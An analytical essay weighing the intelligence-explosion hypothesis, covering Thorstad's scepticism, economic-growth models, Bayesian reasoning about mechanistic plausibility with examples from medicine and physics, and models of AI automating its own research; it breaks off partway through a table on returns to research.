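These are strong replies to Chalmers and Bostrom, but the five reasons are weaker together than they look because the first is not independent of the others. If someone gives the hypothesis a low prior because growth usually runs into scarce ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits, lowering the prior further for those same obstacles counts them twice.

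How fast performance appears to grow also depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. If a player's rating rises linearly, those odds therefore rise exponentially. Thorstad could fairly answer that this makes his opponents' task harder, because they need to say which scale they mean when they predict that intelligence will grow a thousandfold.

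### Ten thousand years of economic growth

Another reply is that accelerating growth is not strange at all. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models total world economic output since 10,000 BC. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman pointed out that this output doubled between 2000 and 2019, when it reached $74 trillion, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. On average, the bigger the economy has become, the faster it has doubled.

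Sceptics about AI usually appeal to an outside view, which judges a case by the base rate for similar cases, against an inside view based on the details of this one. In Roodman's study, the inside view favours the sceptics instead. It suggests that growth this century will settle at 2.5% a year or less, since population growth is slowing and many poor countries will have caught up with rich ones, while the long record of growth suggests that it may speed up again.

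Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses one theory to explain the long acceleration of economic growth and its recent steadiness. For most of history, more output could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers even if it doesn't raise more children. Davidson calls growth explosive if it exceeds 30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900, according to his shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

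There are two good objections to using the long record this way. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, and the data for this period are far better than for any earlier one. Roodman's model doesn't fit these years well. Its median forecast for growth in 2020, based on data up to 2019, was 7%, more than twice the usual rate.

The ancient data are also weak. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so estimates depend on guesses about population and how close people lived to subsistence. A curve drawn through such guesses could look smooth even if growth jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and was steady in between. Roodman himself asks whether those revolutions were one-offs, in an abstract that (Roughly) Daily (2020) reprints. The economist Benjamin Jones, in a review of Davidson's report, also notes that views of the historical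 pattern differ.

Even the reading with two jumps doesn't make another one very improbable. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of an event from its past frequency, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With two jumps in the hundred centuries since farming began to spread, it gives about a 3% chance of a third in the next century. Although that is much lower than Roodman's curve suggests, it is still far above the one in a million that people may have in mind when they call something extraordinary.

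But all of this concerns the economy. Thorstad says in a note that economic versions of the hypothesis are weaker than the one he argues against and, although "highly contentious", "merit serious consideration". One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper thought that if the economy grew hyperbolically, a very large increase in machine intelligence would be unsurprising. But that increase could still fall far short of a thousandfold, because a huge number of AI workers of roughly human ability might be enough to cause explosive economic growth.

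### The two sides often mean different things

In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that people answer his paper by retreating to a "weak singularity hypothesis". In this version, AI reaches human level, but its growth need not accelerate or make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called this "an entirely different claim" that needs a separate discussion, and said he wanted to hold people to what they had said. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom did make strong claims, so Thorstad is criticizing a view that people have actually held.

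Chan and colleagues (2026) defend a claim that is stronger than the weak version but weaker than the one Thorstad targets. They predict that progress will accelerate, with years of it taking months or less, but the acceleration can end well before machines are a thousand times as intelligent as people. They say it must end eventually, because AI will reach computational and physical limits.

These models also measure the efficiency of AI software rather than its intelligence. In their main calculation, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stay at recent estimates and nothing else slows progress. By then software would be about 360 times as efficient, so a developer could run 360 times as many copies of a system on the same chips, but the copies would not necessarily be more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics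 of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that models of this kind describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that modelling an explosion of intelligence remains an unsolved problem.

Thorstad's arguments can therefore succeed against one claim but not the other. If research behaved like the algorithm in his example, with nine tenths of the work speeding up without limit and one tenth not at all, it could never go more than ten times faster. That would rule out a thousandfold acceleration, but progress could still get very close to the pace that Chan and colleagues describe, at which a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

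### A ladder of claims

These claims are easier to compare if each includes everything in the ones before it. The percentages below are only an illustration of what one fairly sympathetic reader might think about the period up to 2050.

| Claim | Chance if the previous claim is true | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work of AI research | 90% | 90% |
| This makes AI progress at least twice as fast | 70% | 63% |
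| Years of progress take months or less (Chan and colleagues) | 40% | 25% |
| Acceleration continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans (Thorstad's target) | 10% | 2.5% |
| All of this takes about 18 months (as in Bostrom's model) | 20% | 0.5% |

Each claim in the table adds something to the ones before it, so the overall chance can't rise as we go down. This is easy to forget because a detailed story in which AI redesigns itself into a godlike intelligence may feel more convincing than the simple claim that research will speed up.

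Evidence for one claim often barely changes the probability of the next. If our reader became certain that AI will do most of AI research, the chance of years of progress in months would rise only from 25% to 28%. The evidence for automation is also much better than the evidence for the acceleration that might follow. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but treats how much acceleration would result as a separate question. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau.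 It also warned that new data on automation may not settle the matter, since the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works. If both camps expect the same data, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the data does little to favour either view.

Even if Thorstad persuaded our reader that there would certainly be no singularity, the chance the reader gives to years of progress in months would fall only from 25% to 23%, because most of the futures with a large acceleration don't include a singularity. Some of his reasons also count directly against this more modest claim, however. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, automation might not even double the pace of progress.

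In some models, growth becomes infinite at a finite date, which is more extreme than anything in the table. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and shows why it is harder to reach than the usual equations suggest. Those equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system takes time to design and train. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so growth can't reach infinity by then, however much each round adds.

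Ord's result makes a literal infinity very unlikely, but an explosion of the size that Thorstad discusses doesn't need one. Suppose a system starts at 1 on some scale and improves in three-month rounds, each of which adds the square of its current level. It goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year.

The third claim in the table is the most important for most practical purposes. At ten times today's pace, if a government took a year to pass a law, AI would advance in that time as much as it now does in ten years. The acceleration would not have to last long to matter, since even six months of it would bring five years of progress at today's pace. Its importance also doesn't depend on whether the resulting systems are three times or three thousand times as intelligent as a person.

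Thorstad says in the interview that arguments about existential risk from AI have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from causes such as global health, and that the singularity hypothesis is among the most influential of those arguments. A donor who gives because of that hypothesis should care a great deal whether its probability is 2.5% or 0.01%, while a donor who worries about a few years of very fast progress has less reason to care.

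### Williams on speed, scale and direction

Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic, in his sense, accepts that AI has made rapid progress, doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. He starts from the same default as Thorstad. "Crazy things rarely happen", he writes, and people who expect superintelligence soon are predicting that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years.

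But he applies this default only to the speed and scale of what they predict, not to its direction. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and the world may change more gradually. He also thinks no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side might be completely right, and societies should take that possibility into account when deciding what to do. He cites an assessment by the research organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. If that is correct, something close to the second claim in the table has already happened at one company, at least as measured by benchmarks.

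Agreement about direction can be of little practical use, though. In 1969 some people expected astronauts to live on Mars by the end of the century. They were right that spacecraft would go there, but anyone who planned for a colony would have wasted the money. Williams's distinction is most useful when the direction alone would change what people should do, as it does with the automation of AI research. Governments and companies have reason to monitor that automation even if it only doubles the pace of progress.

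### Which claims deserve a low prior?

The first two claims in the table are not extraordinary. New tools have sped up research many times, as better chips did for chip design, and AI already does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. These claims seem extraordinary only when judged by how AI looked several years ago.

The claim that years of progress could happen in months deserves a fairly low prior, but not an extraordinarily low one. Many technologies have helped to improve themselves without causing anything like a tenfold acceleration, and the advanced economies have grown steadily through all of them. But none of those technologies could replace the researchers. A prior of around 5% seems reasonable before looking at the specific evidence about AI research. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 would then make the claim as likely as not, which is a demanding standard,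 but one that a good set of measurements could meet.

Thorstad is right that a singularity in his sense deserves a much lower prior than a shorter explosion, because it requires everything the shorter one does plus many more doublings before growth levels off. How much lower the prior should be depends on which kind of growth we compare it with. World population is projected to double fewer than three times between 1900 and its peak. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 25 doublings. So knowing that growth will eventually end is only weak evidence that it will end soon. But the transistor count grew exponentially rather than at an accelerating rate, and sustaining that growth took enormous increases in labour and capital.

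The transistor figures also show why it is hard to put a number on this claim. Thorstad points out that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, which few people would accept. His opponents have not yet offered a scale on which "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" has a clear meaning, and without one nobody can work out how strongly any evidence supports the claim.

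## How much should a plausible mechanism count when the conclusion sounds absurd?

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the case for one rests mainly on an account of how it would happen. Mechanistic plausibility is how well a claim fits a known or credible account of this kind. Medical researchers have long argued about its value, because they often notice a link, such as one between an occupation and a disease, well before anyone can explain it.

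### Chimney sweeps and heart drugs

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill included biological plausibility among nine things to consider before deciding that one thing causes another. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill called it helpful but was convinced that "we cannot demand" it, since what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. In the eighteenth century the surgeon Percivall Pott noticed that chimney sweeps got far more scrotal cancer than other men, and no biology of the day could support or refute him. To illustrate a ridiculous inference, a nineteenth-century essayist imagined a ship's passenger who caught typhus and blamed the vermin on the bodies of the sick, though we now know that lice do spread typhus.

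Hill also described a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners, sixteen died of lung cancer in ten years and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At ordinary death rates, the expected numbers were one and less than one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but the excess was so far beyond chance that the missing mechanism hardly mattered, and Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the work a grave hazard.

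Hill did consider mechanisms, though. He wanted a causal claim to be coherent, meaning that it shouldn't seriously conflict with known facts about the disease. According to *Protocol*, a plan for a review of face mask research, evidence about how bacteria become resistant kept him from taking the success of his own trial of the tuberculosis drug streptomycin as establishing that the drug worked.

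The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson ask for more than Hill did, holding that scientists can establish a cause only with evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who include Williamson, defend this view in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* A correlation between A and B can come from chance, a biased choice of patients, or a third factor that affects both. If A causes B, some mechanism must connect them and be powerful enough to account for the size of the correlation. Scientists don't always need the details of the mechanism, because a good randomised trial can itself be evidence that one exists.

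Critics reply that mechanisms have a bad record when doctors rely on them alone. The philosopher Jeremy Howick, whose objections Jones and colleagues discuss, lists treatments that seemed to make sense but did no good or did harm, including bloodletting and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. He also lists drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors gave to patients after heart attacks because those with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. In 1989 researchers stopped part of a large trial early because more of the patients on the drugs were dying. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, as expected, but they had another effect that killed people. Knowing one way A promotes B doesn't tell us what else A does or what might counteract it.

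*Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* argues that plausibility is relevant to causation but external to any particular study, and so warns against using it to judge whether a study's evidence is valid. In Bayesian terms, a mechanism belongs in the prior, while the quality of the study determines the likelihood ratio. Researchers often mix up the two. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) observe in *Turtles all the way down* that many write at length about a possible mechanism because they assume that having one reflects the quality of their work.

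*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, who point out that a relationship someone predicted is much more convincing than one they explained afterwards. Somebody can think of a plausible explanation for almost any result once it is known.

### Homeopathy and prayers for the past

The lack of a mechanism was a weak objection to Pott's finding, but it is a strong one to homeopathy. Homeopaths take a substance that would cause a patient's symptoms in a healthy person and dilute it repeatedly, shaking it each time. They believe further dilution makes it more potent. A common strength, 30C, means thirty dilutions of one part in a hundred, or a total factor of 10⁶⁰. A litre of water contains only about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so a dose almost certainly contains none of the original substance.

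In 2010 a committee of the British House of Commons agreed that homeopathy was scientifically implausible but gave the point almost no weight, because doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone understood them. Turner (2017), in *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, argues that the committee confused not knowing how a treatment works, which is poor evidence against it, with having good reason to think that nothing could make it work, which is strong evidence against it. Turner argues that the committee's own statements about chemistry and physics amounted to the second claim, but leaves open whether those statements are true.

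One of his examples is a spoof trial by the doctor Leonard Leibovici. In 2000 Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and chose one group to receive prayers. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Readers can reject the conclusion without finding a flaw in the statistics, because a prayer in 2000 can't shorten a fever in 1993.

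How much a missing mechanism should count depends on how likely people would be to know the mechanism if the claim were true. Suppose doctors in Pott's time could explain 5% of the real causes of disease. They would lack an explanation for 95% of true claims and, let's say, all false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the missing mechanism barely changes the odds. Now suppose scientists today could explain 99.9% of the ways a solution can affect the body. They would lack an explanation for only 0.1% of true claims, so the missing mechanism would divide the odds by 1,000.

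Homeopaths can point to randomised trials with positive results. *The Need for Multidisciplinary Research within the History and Theory of Homeopathy* uses Bayes' theorem to explain why these haven't persuaded critics, whose priors are very low, and concludes that each side will keep its view almost regardless of what the trials show. That doesn't follow, because six independent positive trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a prior of one in a million to about 50%. Critics who still aren't persuaded by dozens of positive trials need a reason to think the trials share a source of error.

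In published placebo-controlled trials, homeopathy appears to beat placebo by about 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers who calculated this figure treated homeopathy as a "null field", in which there is nothing to find and any apparent effect measures the field's bias, as Erdfelder, Nagel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncovering Null Effects in Null Fields*. Taken alone, that reasoning is circular, because it assumes that homeopathy doesn't work. Erdfelder and colleagues (2024) avoided this assumption by using the same trials to estimate both the true effect and the share of results that researchers published only if they were statistically significant. Their estimate of the true effect was close to zero.

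Supporters of homeopathy read the trials differently. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, a review of earlier analyses, finds positive effects beyond placebo and rates the quality of the evidence as similar to or higher than that for 90% of medical interventions. If that rating is right, the low prior on homeopathy is also a reason to doubt the evidence for those other interventions. Trials that can show an effect of 0.36 for a treatment that does nothing can presumably do the same for an ineffective treatment that sounds sensible, and fewer people will look for the error in that case.

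### Continents and moonshine

Scientists have also rejected true claims because they lacked a known mechanism. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the rocks and fossils on the two sides match. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and from tides had moved the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Partly for this reason, most geologists rejected drift until the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that new crust was forming along undersea ridges and spreading outwards.

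Jeffreys had refuted one mechanism. Nothing he calculated showed that continents couldn't move in some other way, and the fossils still needed explaining.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about nuclear power. In a talk on 11 September 1933, he described the huge store of energy in atomic nuclei and said that anyone who hoped to use it was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, as Häggström (2026) recounts in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Rutherford was thinking of experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would need a beam only to start it. The number of neutrons would double at every step,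 and eighty doublings would be enough to split every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard's idea of a chain reaction didn't show that a bomb was possible, because in 1933 nobody knew of an element that could sustain one. Physicists didn't discover that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. A sensible observer might have raised their estimate from 1% to perhaps 5% on hearing Szilard's idea, and much further in 1939. Rutherford's low estimate was reasonable for the methods he knew, but he had no reason to think he knew them all.

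Machines smarter than people are like drifting continents and nuclear power in that no law of physics rules them out, whereas a perpetual motion machine would have to break one. Even the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who thinks the arguments for superintelligence are silly, accepts in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his blog Idle Words, that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. The physical limits Thorstad discusses could still rule out some of the larger and faster versions of an intelligence explosion, but each version needs its own calculation.

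Known laws can also mislead if people apply them to an incomplete picture. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the physics of heat to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Kelvin's calculation gave almost no chance to an Earth billions of years old. That was the chance if the calculation was sound, and a careful reader in 1890 should also have allowed for the possibility that it wasn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general rule:

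probability of the claim = P(account sound) × P(claim if sound) + P(account unsound) × P(claim if unsound)

They were concerned with reports that put the risk of a catastrophe extremely low. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The real risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. One safety argument for a particle collider needed about thirty steps to reach a risk below two in a billion a year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

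The same rule applies to an argument that something strange will probably happen. Suppose someone hears a detailed account of how AI will far exceed human ability. They give the account a 30% chance of being sound, and the outcome an 80% chance if it is. If the account is unsound, they return to their earlier feeling that the outcome is far-fetched and give it a 1% chance. Their overall probability for the outcome is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 25%.

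This person thinks the account is probably wrong, but should still consider its conclusion 25 times as likely as before. Reporting 80% would ignore the chance that the account is wrong, and staying at 1% would treat it as certainly wrong. The table shows how the answer changes with the two inputs that people are most likely to dispute. The chance of the outcome if the account is sound stays at 80% throughout.

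| Chance that the account is sound | Claim has a 1% chance otherwise | Claim has a 10% chance otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% |
| 30% | 25% | 31% |
| 60% | 48% | 52% |

To keep the claim at 2% or below in the middle column, a sceptic has to be about 99% sure that the account is wrong. That is sometimes reasonable. For example, anyone who accepts standard physics should be at least that sure that the account of how homeopathic dilution works is wrong. But a sceptic needs a specific objection to justify that much confidence, because few people can be right 99% of the time about arguments they haven't examined.

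The right-hand column matters when a claim has support that doesn't depend on the proposed mechanism. Jeffreys could fairly have given Wegener's forces a 1% chance of being adequate. If geologists gave drift a 1% chance of having happened some other way, their overall estimate for drift would be about 2%. But the fossils and coastlines were evidence for drift whatever had caused it. Someone who thought they justified a 30% chance of drift without Wegener's forces would have had an overall estimate of about 30%, and showing that those forces were inadequate would barely have changed it.

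For Ord and colleagues, an account is sound if its theory is adequate, the model built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If these had chances of 60%, 55% and 90%, each given the ones before, the account would have about a 30% chance of being sound. Checking every calculation and finding no errors would raise that only to 33%, and the probability of the claim from 25% to 27%. People check arithmetic because it's easy to check, but most of the doubt about an AI forecast is in the theory and the model.

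The rule doesn't mean we should take every wild claim seriously. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can completely rule out a dropped pencil destroying the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops the pencil. Our reasoning could be wrong, but that possibility alone gives us no reason to expect disaster from an action rather than from its opposite.

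### Why details make a story convincing

A mechanism is also much of what makes an explanation satisfying, and people can easily mistake a satisfying explanation for a probable one. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* describes how the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis puzzled over two maternity clinics in Vienna. About 10% of mothers died of fever in the first and less than 4% in the second, and women begged to be admitted to the second. They had good evidence that something about the first clinic was dangerous, but "because she gave birth in the First Clinic" was an unsatisfying explanation of a death, since it gave no mechanism.

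In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. This can't be right, since every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the story more convincing because it supplies a cause, but it also makes the story less likely because it is one more thing that has to happen.

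In the example that came to 25%, the proposed mechanism contributes 24 percentage points and every other route contributes less than one. Many forecasts that AI will surpass humans depend on automated AI research in the same way.

Hearing a mechanism can still be a good reason to raise an estimate. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland may have had good reason to think a suspension more likely once someone mentioned it. The mistake is to judge the detailed story more likely than its ending. Listeners should also ask what the story leaves out. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whom Jones and colleagues quote, says that accounts of mechanisms in medicine are usually incomplete but give the illusion of a complete, often linear, story.

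Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by breaking a forecast into many premises and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. Cegłowski lists six premises behind the argument for superintelligence, including that the brain is ordinary matter, that computers can still get much smaller and faster, and that an AI will want to improve itself. If each has an 80% chance of being true, multiplying gives a 26% chance that all six are. But premises like these are often true or false together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that engineers can readily improve intelligence. If they can, each premise has a 98% chance of being true, and if they can't, each has a 62% chance. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but if they are otherwise independent, the chance that all six are true is now 47%.

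The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Anyone can split six steps into twelve, and if they cautiously keep giving each one 80%, the total falls to 7% even though nothing about the world has changed. A list of steps usually describes only one route to the outcome. In 1933 a sceptic could have multiplied the probabilities of solving each problem in getting power from particle beams and correctly reached a tiny number, but that estimate would not have applied to chain reactions.

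The best way to guard against both errors is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then add the probability of reaching the same outcome by another route.

### Should people distrust clever arguments?

Many people assume that an argument like this contains a mistake because its conclusion is absurd, without working through it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended something close to this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which begins with a friend's complaint that job applicants lacked the skill of believing arguments, meaning that they didn't accept the conclusions of valid ones. As Cegłowski retells the essay, Alexander used to read alternative histories by cranks and find each one convincing, then read the rebuttals and find those convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he was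 too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement on such subjects.

In Bayesian terms, a convincing argument is weak evidence if the reader finds skilful arguments for false claims convincing almost as often as those for true ones. Suppose a reader is convinced by 90% of skilful arguments for true claims and 75% of skilful arguments for false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so a claim the reader thought 1% likely should rise to about 1.2%, however certain the reader feels.

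Cegłowski applies the idea to AI. He imagines visitors in robes who explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case seems ironclad, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and he thinks that is reason enough to reject it. He reacts the same way to belief in superintelligence, where he sees a promise of immortality, demands for money, and clever people who reach preposterous conclusions through long chains of abstract reasoning that nobody can test.

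The believers' robes are weaker evidence against the idea than Cegłowski suggests. The first people to take up a strange idea tend to be strange whether or not it is true, so their oddness does little to distinguish true ideas from false ones. A reader who can't evaluate an argument should return to the prior they held before hearing it, and Alexander's reason for distrusting persuasion doesn't justify going lower. Cegłowski's complaint that nobody could test the idea was fair in 2016, but by 2026 researchers could measure parts of it, such as the share of a company's AI research done by AI.

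Cegłowski also has a better argument, about when to trust abstract reasoning. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. Cegłowski thinks they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. He thinks we understand the mind only about as well as alchemists understood matter. In terms of the formula, he gives the theory behind superintelligence a very low chance of being adequate.

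Even predictions based on well-understood physics can fail, however. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because, as Ord and colleagues explain, the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The alchemists' theory was wrong, but as Cegłowski himself points out, physicists can now turn base metals into gold, though the gold is radioactive. A bad theory of how to do something is weak evidence that nobody will ever do it, though it is better evidence that the people who hold the theory won't do it soon.

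Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view of absurdity. In a passage that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the tendency to reject whatever sounds absurd. He says the heuristic works well for everyday questions, since objects seldom fall upwards. It fails when people know a deeper law that should override appearances, as when a helium balloon rises, or when they ignore abstract evidence they have. It also fails over long periods, because the surface features of the world change. In 1913 prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" claim that people would soon be able to send a human voice across the Atlantic. But Yudkowsky adds that none of the last century's absurd-sounding events broke the law of conservation of energy.

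He goes on to say that for predicting the future, the heuristic has done worse than answering "I don't know". This is probably wrong, because he considers only the absurd-sounding things that happened. Many more absurd-sounding predictions must have failed, and hardly anyone remembers them. If fifty in a thousand came true, someone who gave each a 5% chance would have done far better than someone who gave each 50%. Someone who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would have done badly, because they would have expected none of the fifty. The feeling of absurdity can therefore justify a low probability, but a negligible one requires stronger grounds, such as a conflict with conservation of energy.

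The objection that a claim about AI sounds like science fiction deserves the same treatment. Science fiction contains video calls and journeys to the Moon as well as time travel and perpetual motion. A claim that resembles it is unlike ordinary life, which is a reason for some doubt, but we can't infer from the resemblance whether anything prevents the claim from being true.

Alexander's later essay explains why nobody can give up the heuristic completely. He had dismissed as absurd a plan to build a skyscraper as long as Ireland in the Saudi desert. He could instead have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but that would assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. Evidence for that assumption would rest on further assumptions, such as that they have no secret construction technology. Every argument eventually relies on rejecting some claim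 without refuting it, because it seems too silly.

He thinks it is fine to stop at a point that everyone in the discussion accepts, but not to call a claim absurd when its truth is the question and informed people disagree about it. The dispute over AI is largely of this second kind. He also suggests tracking how often your predictions come true. If events you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are stopping too soon.

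### Can anyone rationally expect a technology that nobody knows how to build?

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi offers an argument that would make such scorekeeping unnecessary. In a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, which Häggström quotes at length, she calls the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 completely baseless. The claim depends on machines that can build machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can say exactly which operations such a machine would have to carry out, because nobody knows how to build something smarter than us. If anyone knew, she says, they would have done it already. She concludes that the idea is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

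Häggström, who works at the same institute, objected on 7 November 2026 that the argument would apply equally to every future technology, because the only fact it uses about AI is that the technology doesn't exist yet. Economists would then have no rational basis for forecasting growth, which depends largely on inventions that nobody has made. Hattiangadi's reasoning would also imply that Albert Einstein and Szilard had no basis for their August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be possible.

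He is right, and her premise about knowing the operations is also doubtful. Developers of modern AI train a system on large amounts of data rather than writing out its operations, and even they find the resulting operations hard to interpret. In 2020 nobody could have listed the steps by which a machine would prove an open conjecture, yet machines now prove such conjectures. People can also know how to build something and not have built it yet, because it may take years of work or more money than anyone has wanted to spend.

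Häggström borrows a more careful version of her point from the writer Nassim Taleb, who observed that anyone who can predict the invention of the wheel already knows what a wheel looks like and is well on the way to making one. Taleb meant this as a warning that prediction is difficult. If so, the lack of a known recipe is a good reason to spread a forecast over many years and to distrust anyone who is sure about 2030, but it can't show that the probability is close to zero by 2030 or any other date.

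The atomic bomb shows how much an incomplete mechanism can count as evidence. In 1933 Szilard had a mechanism but no element that would make it work, and anyone who forecast a bomb within twelve years would have been right, but mostly by guessing. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium and measured that each fission released more than one neutron. They still didn't know how to separate enough uranium-235, but they knew which problems were left, and six years later the United States had a bomb. Whether the feedback loop in AI research is closer to Szilard's idea of 1933 or to the physics of 1939 depends on how many of its steps people have measured.

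## How well supported is the mechanism by which AI would speed up its own progress?

Researchers have measured more of this feedback loop than Szilard could measure of his chain reaction in 1933. They can measure how much research AI does at the leading companies, and they have begun to check whether progress is speeding up as a result. They know much less about whether the speed-up would sustain itself, which an intelligence explosion requires.

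### The loop

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research add to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which expand the workforce further. They focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code behind AI, because a company can put a better system to work almost immediately, while new chips take years to manufacture. Their calculations therefore keep the number of chips fixed.

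The workforce can still grow, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of a system. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ.

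This calculation assumes an AI that doesn't exist yet, one as good as an expert researcher that costs no more to run than today's AI. It also assumes that all the computing power now serving OpenAI's customers would run this AI instead. If the AI can't solve a problem, all twenty million copies may fail at it in the same way.

Chan and colleagues also point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, but this is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine of them, but it wouldn't serve ten times as many if a hundred cooks had to share the same stove. How well this analogy fits AI research depends on how much the research needs things other than researchers.

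### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Even when nothing else is in short supply, improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.64 times as much research as the one before. But the last doubling also doubled the workforce, so the next one takes only 1.64/2, or 82%, as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, and twice as many workers need 35% longer to do it. In general, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

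2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent figure that Chan and colleagues use, and shows when software would be improving at ten times today's rate.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
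| 0.7 | 135% | never | – |
| 1.0 | 100% | never | – |
| 1.2 | 89% | 37 months | 1,000,000-fold |
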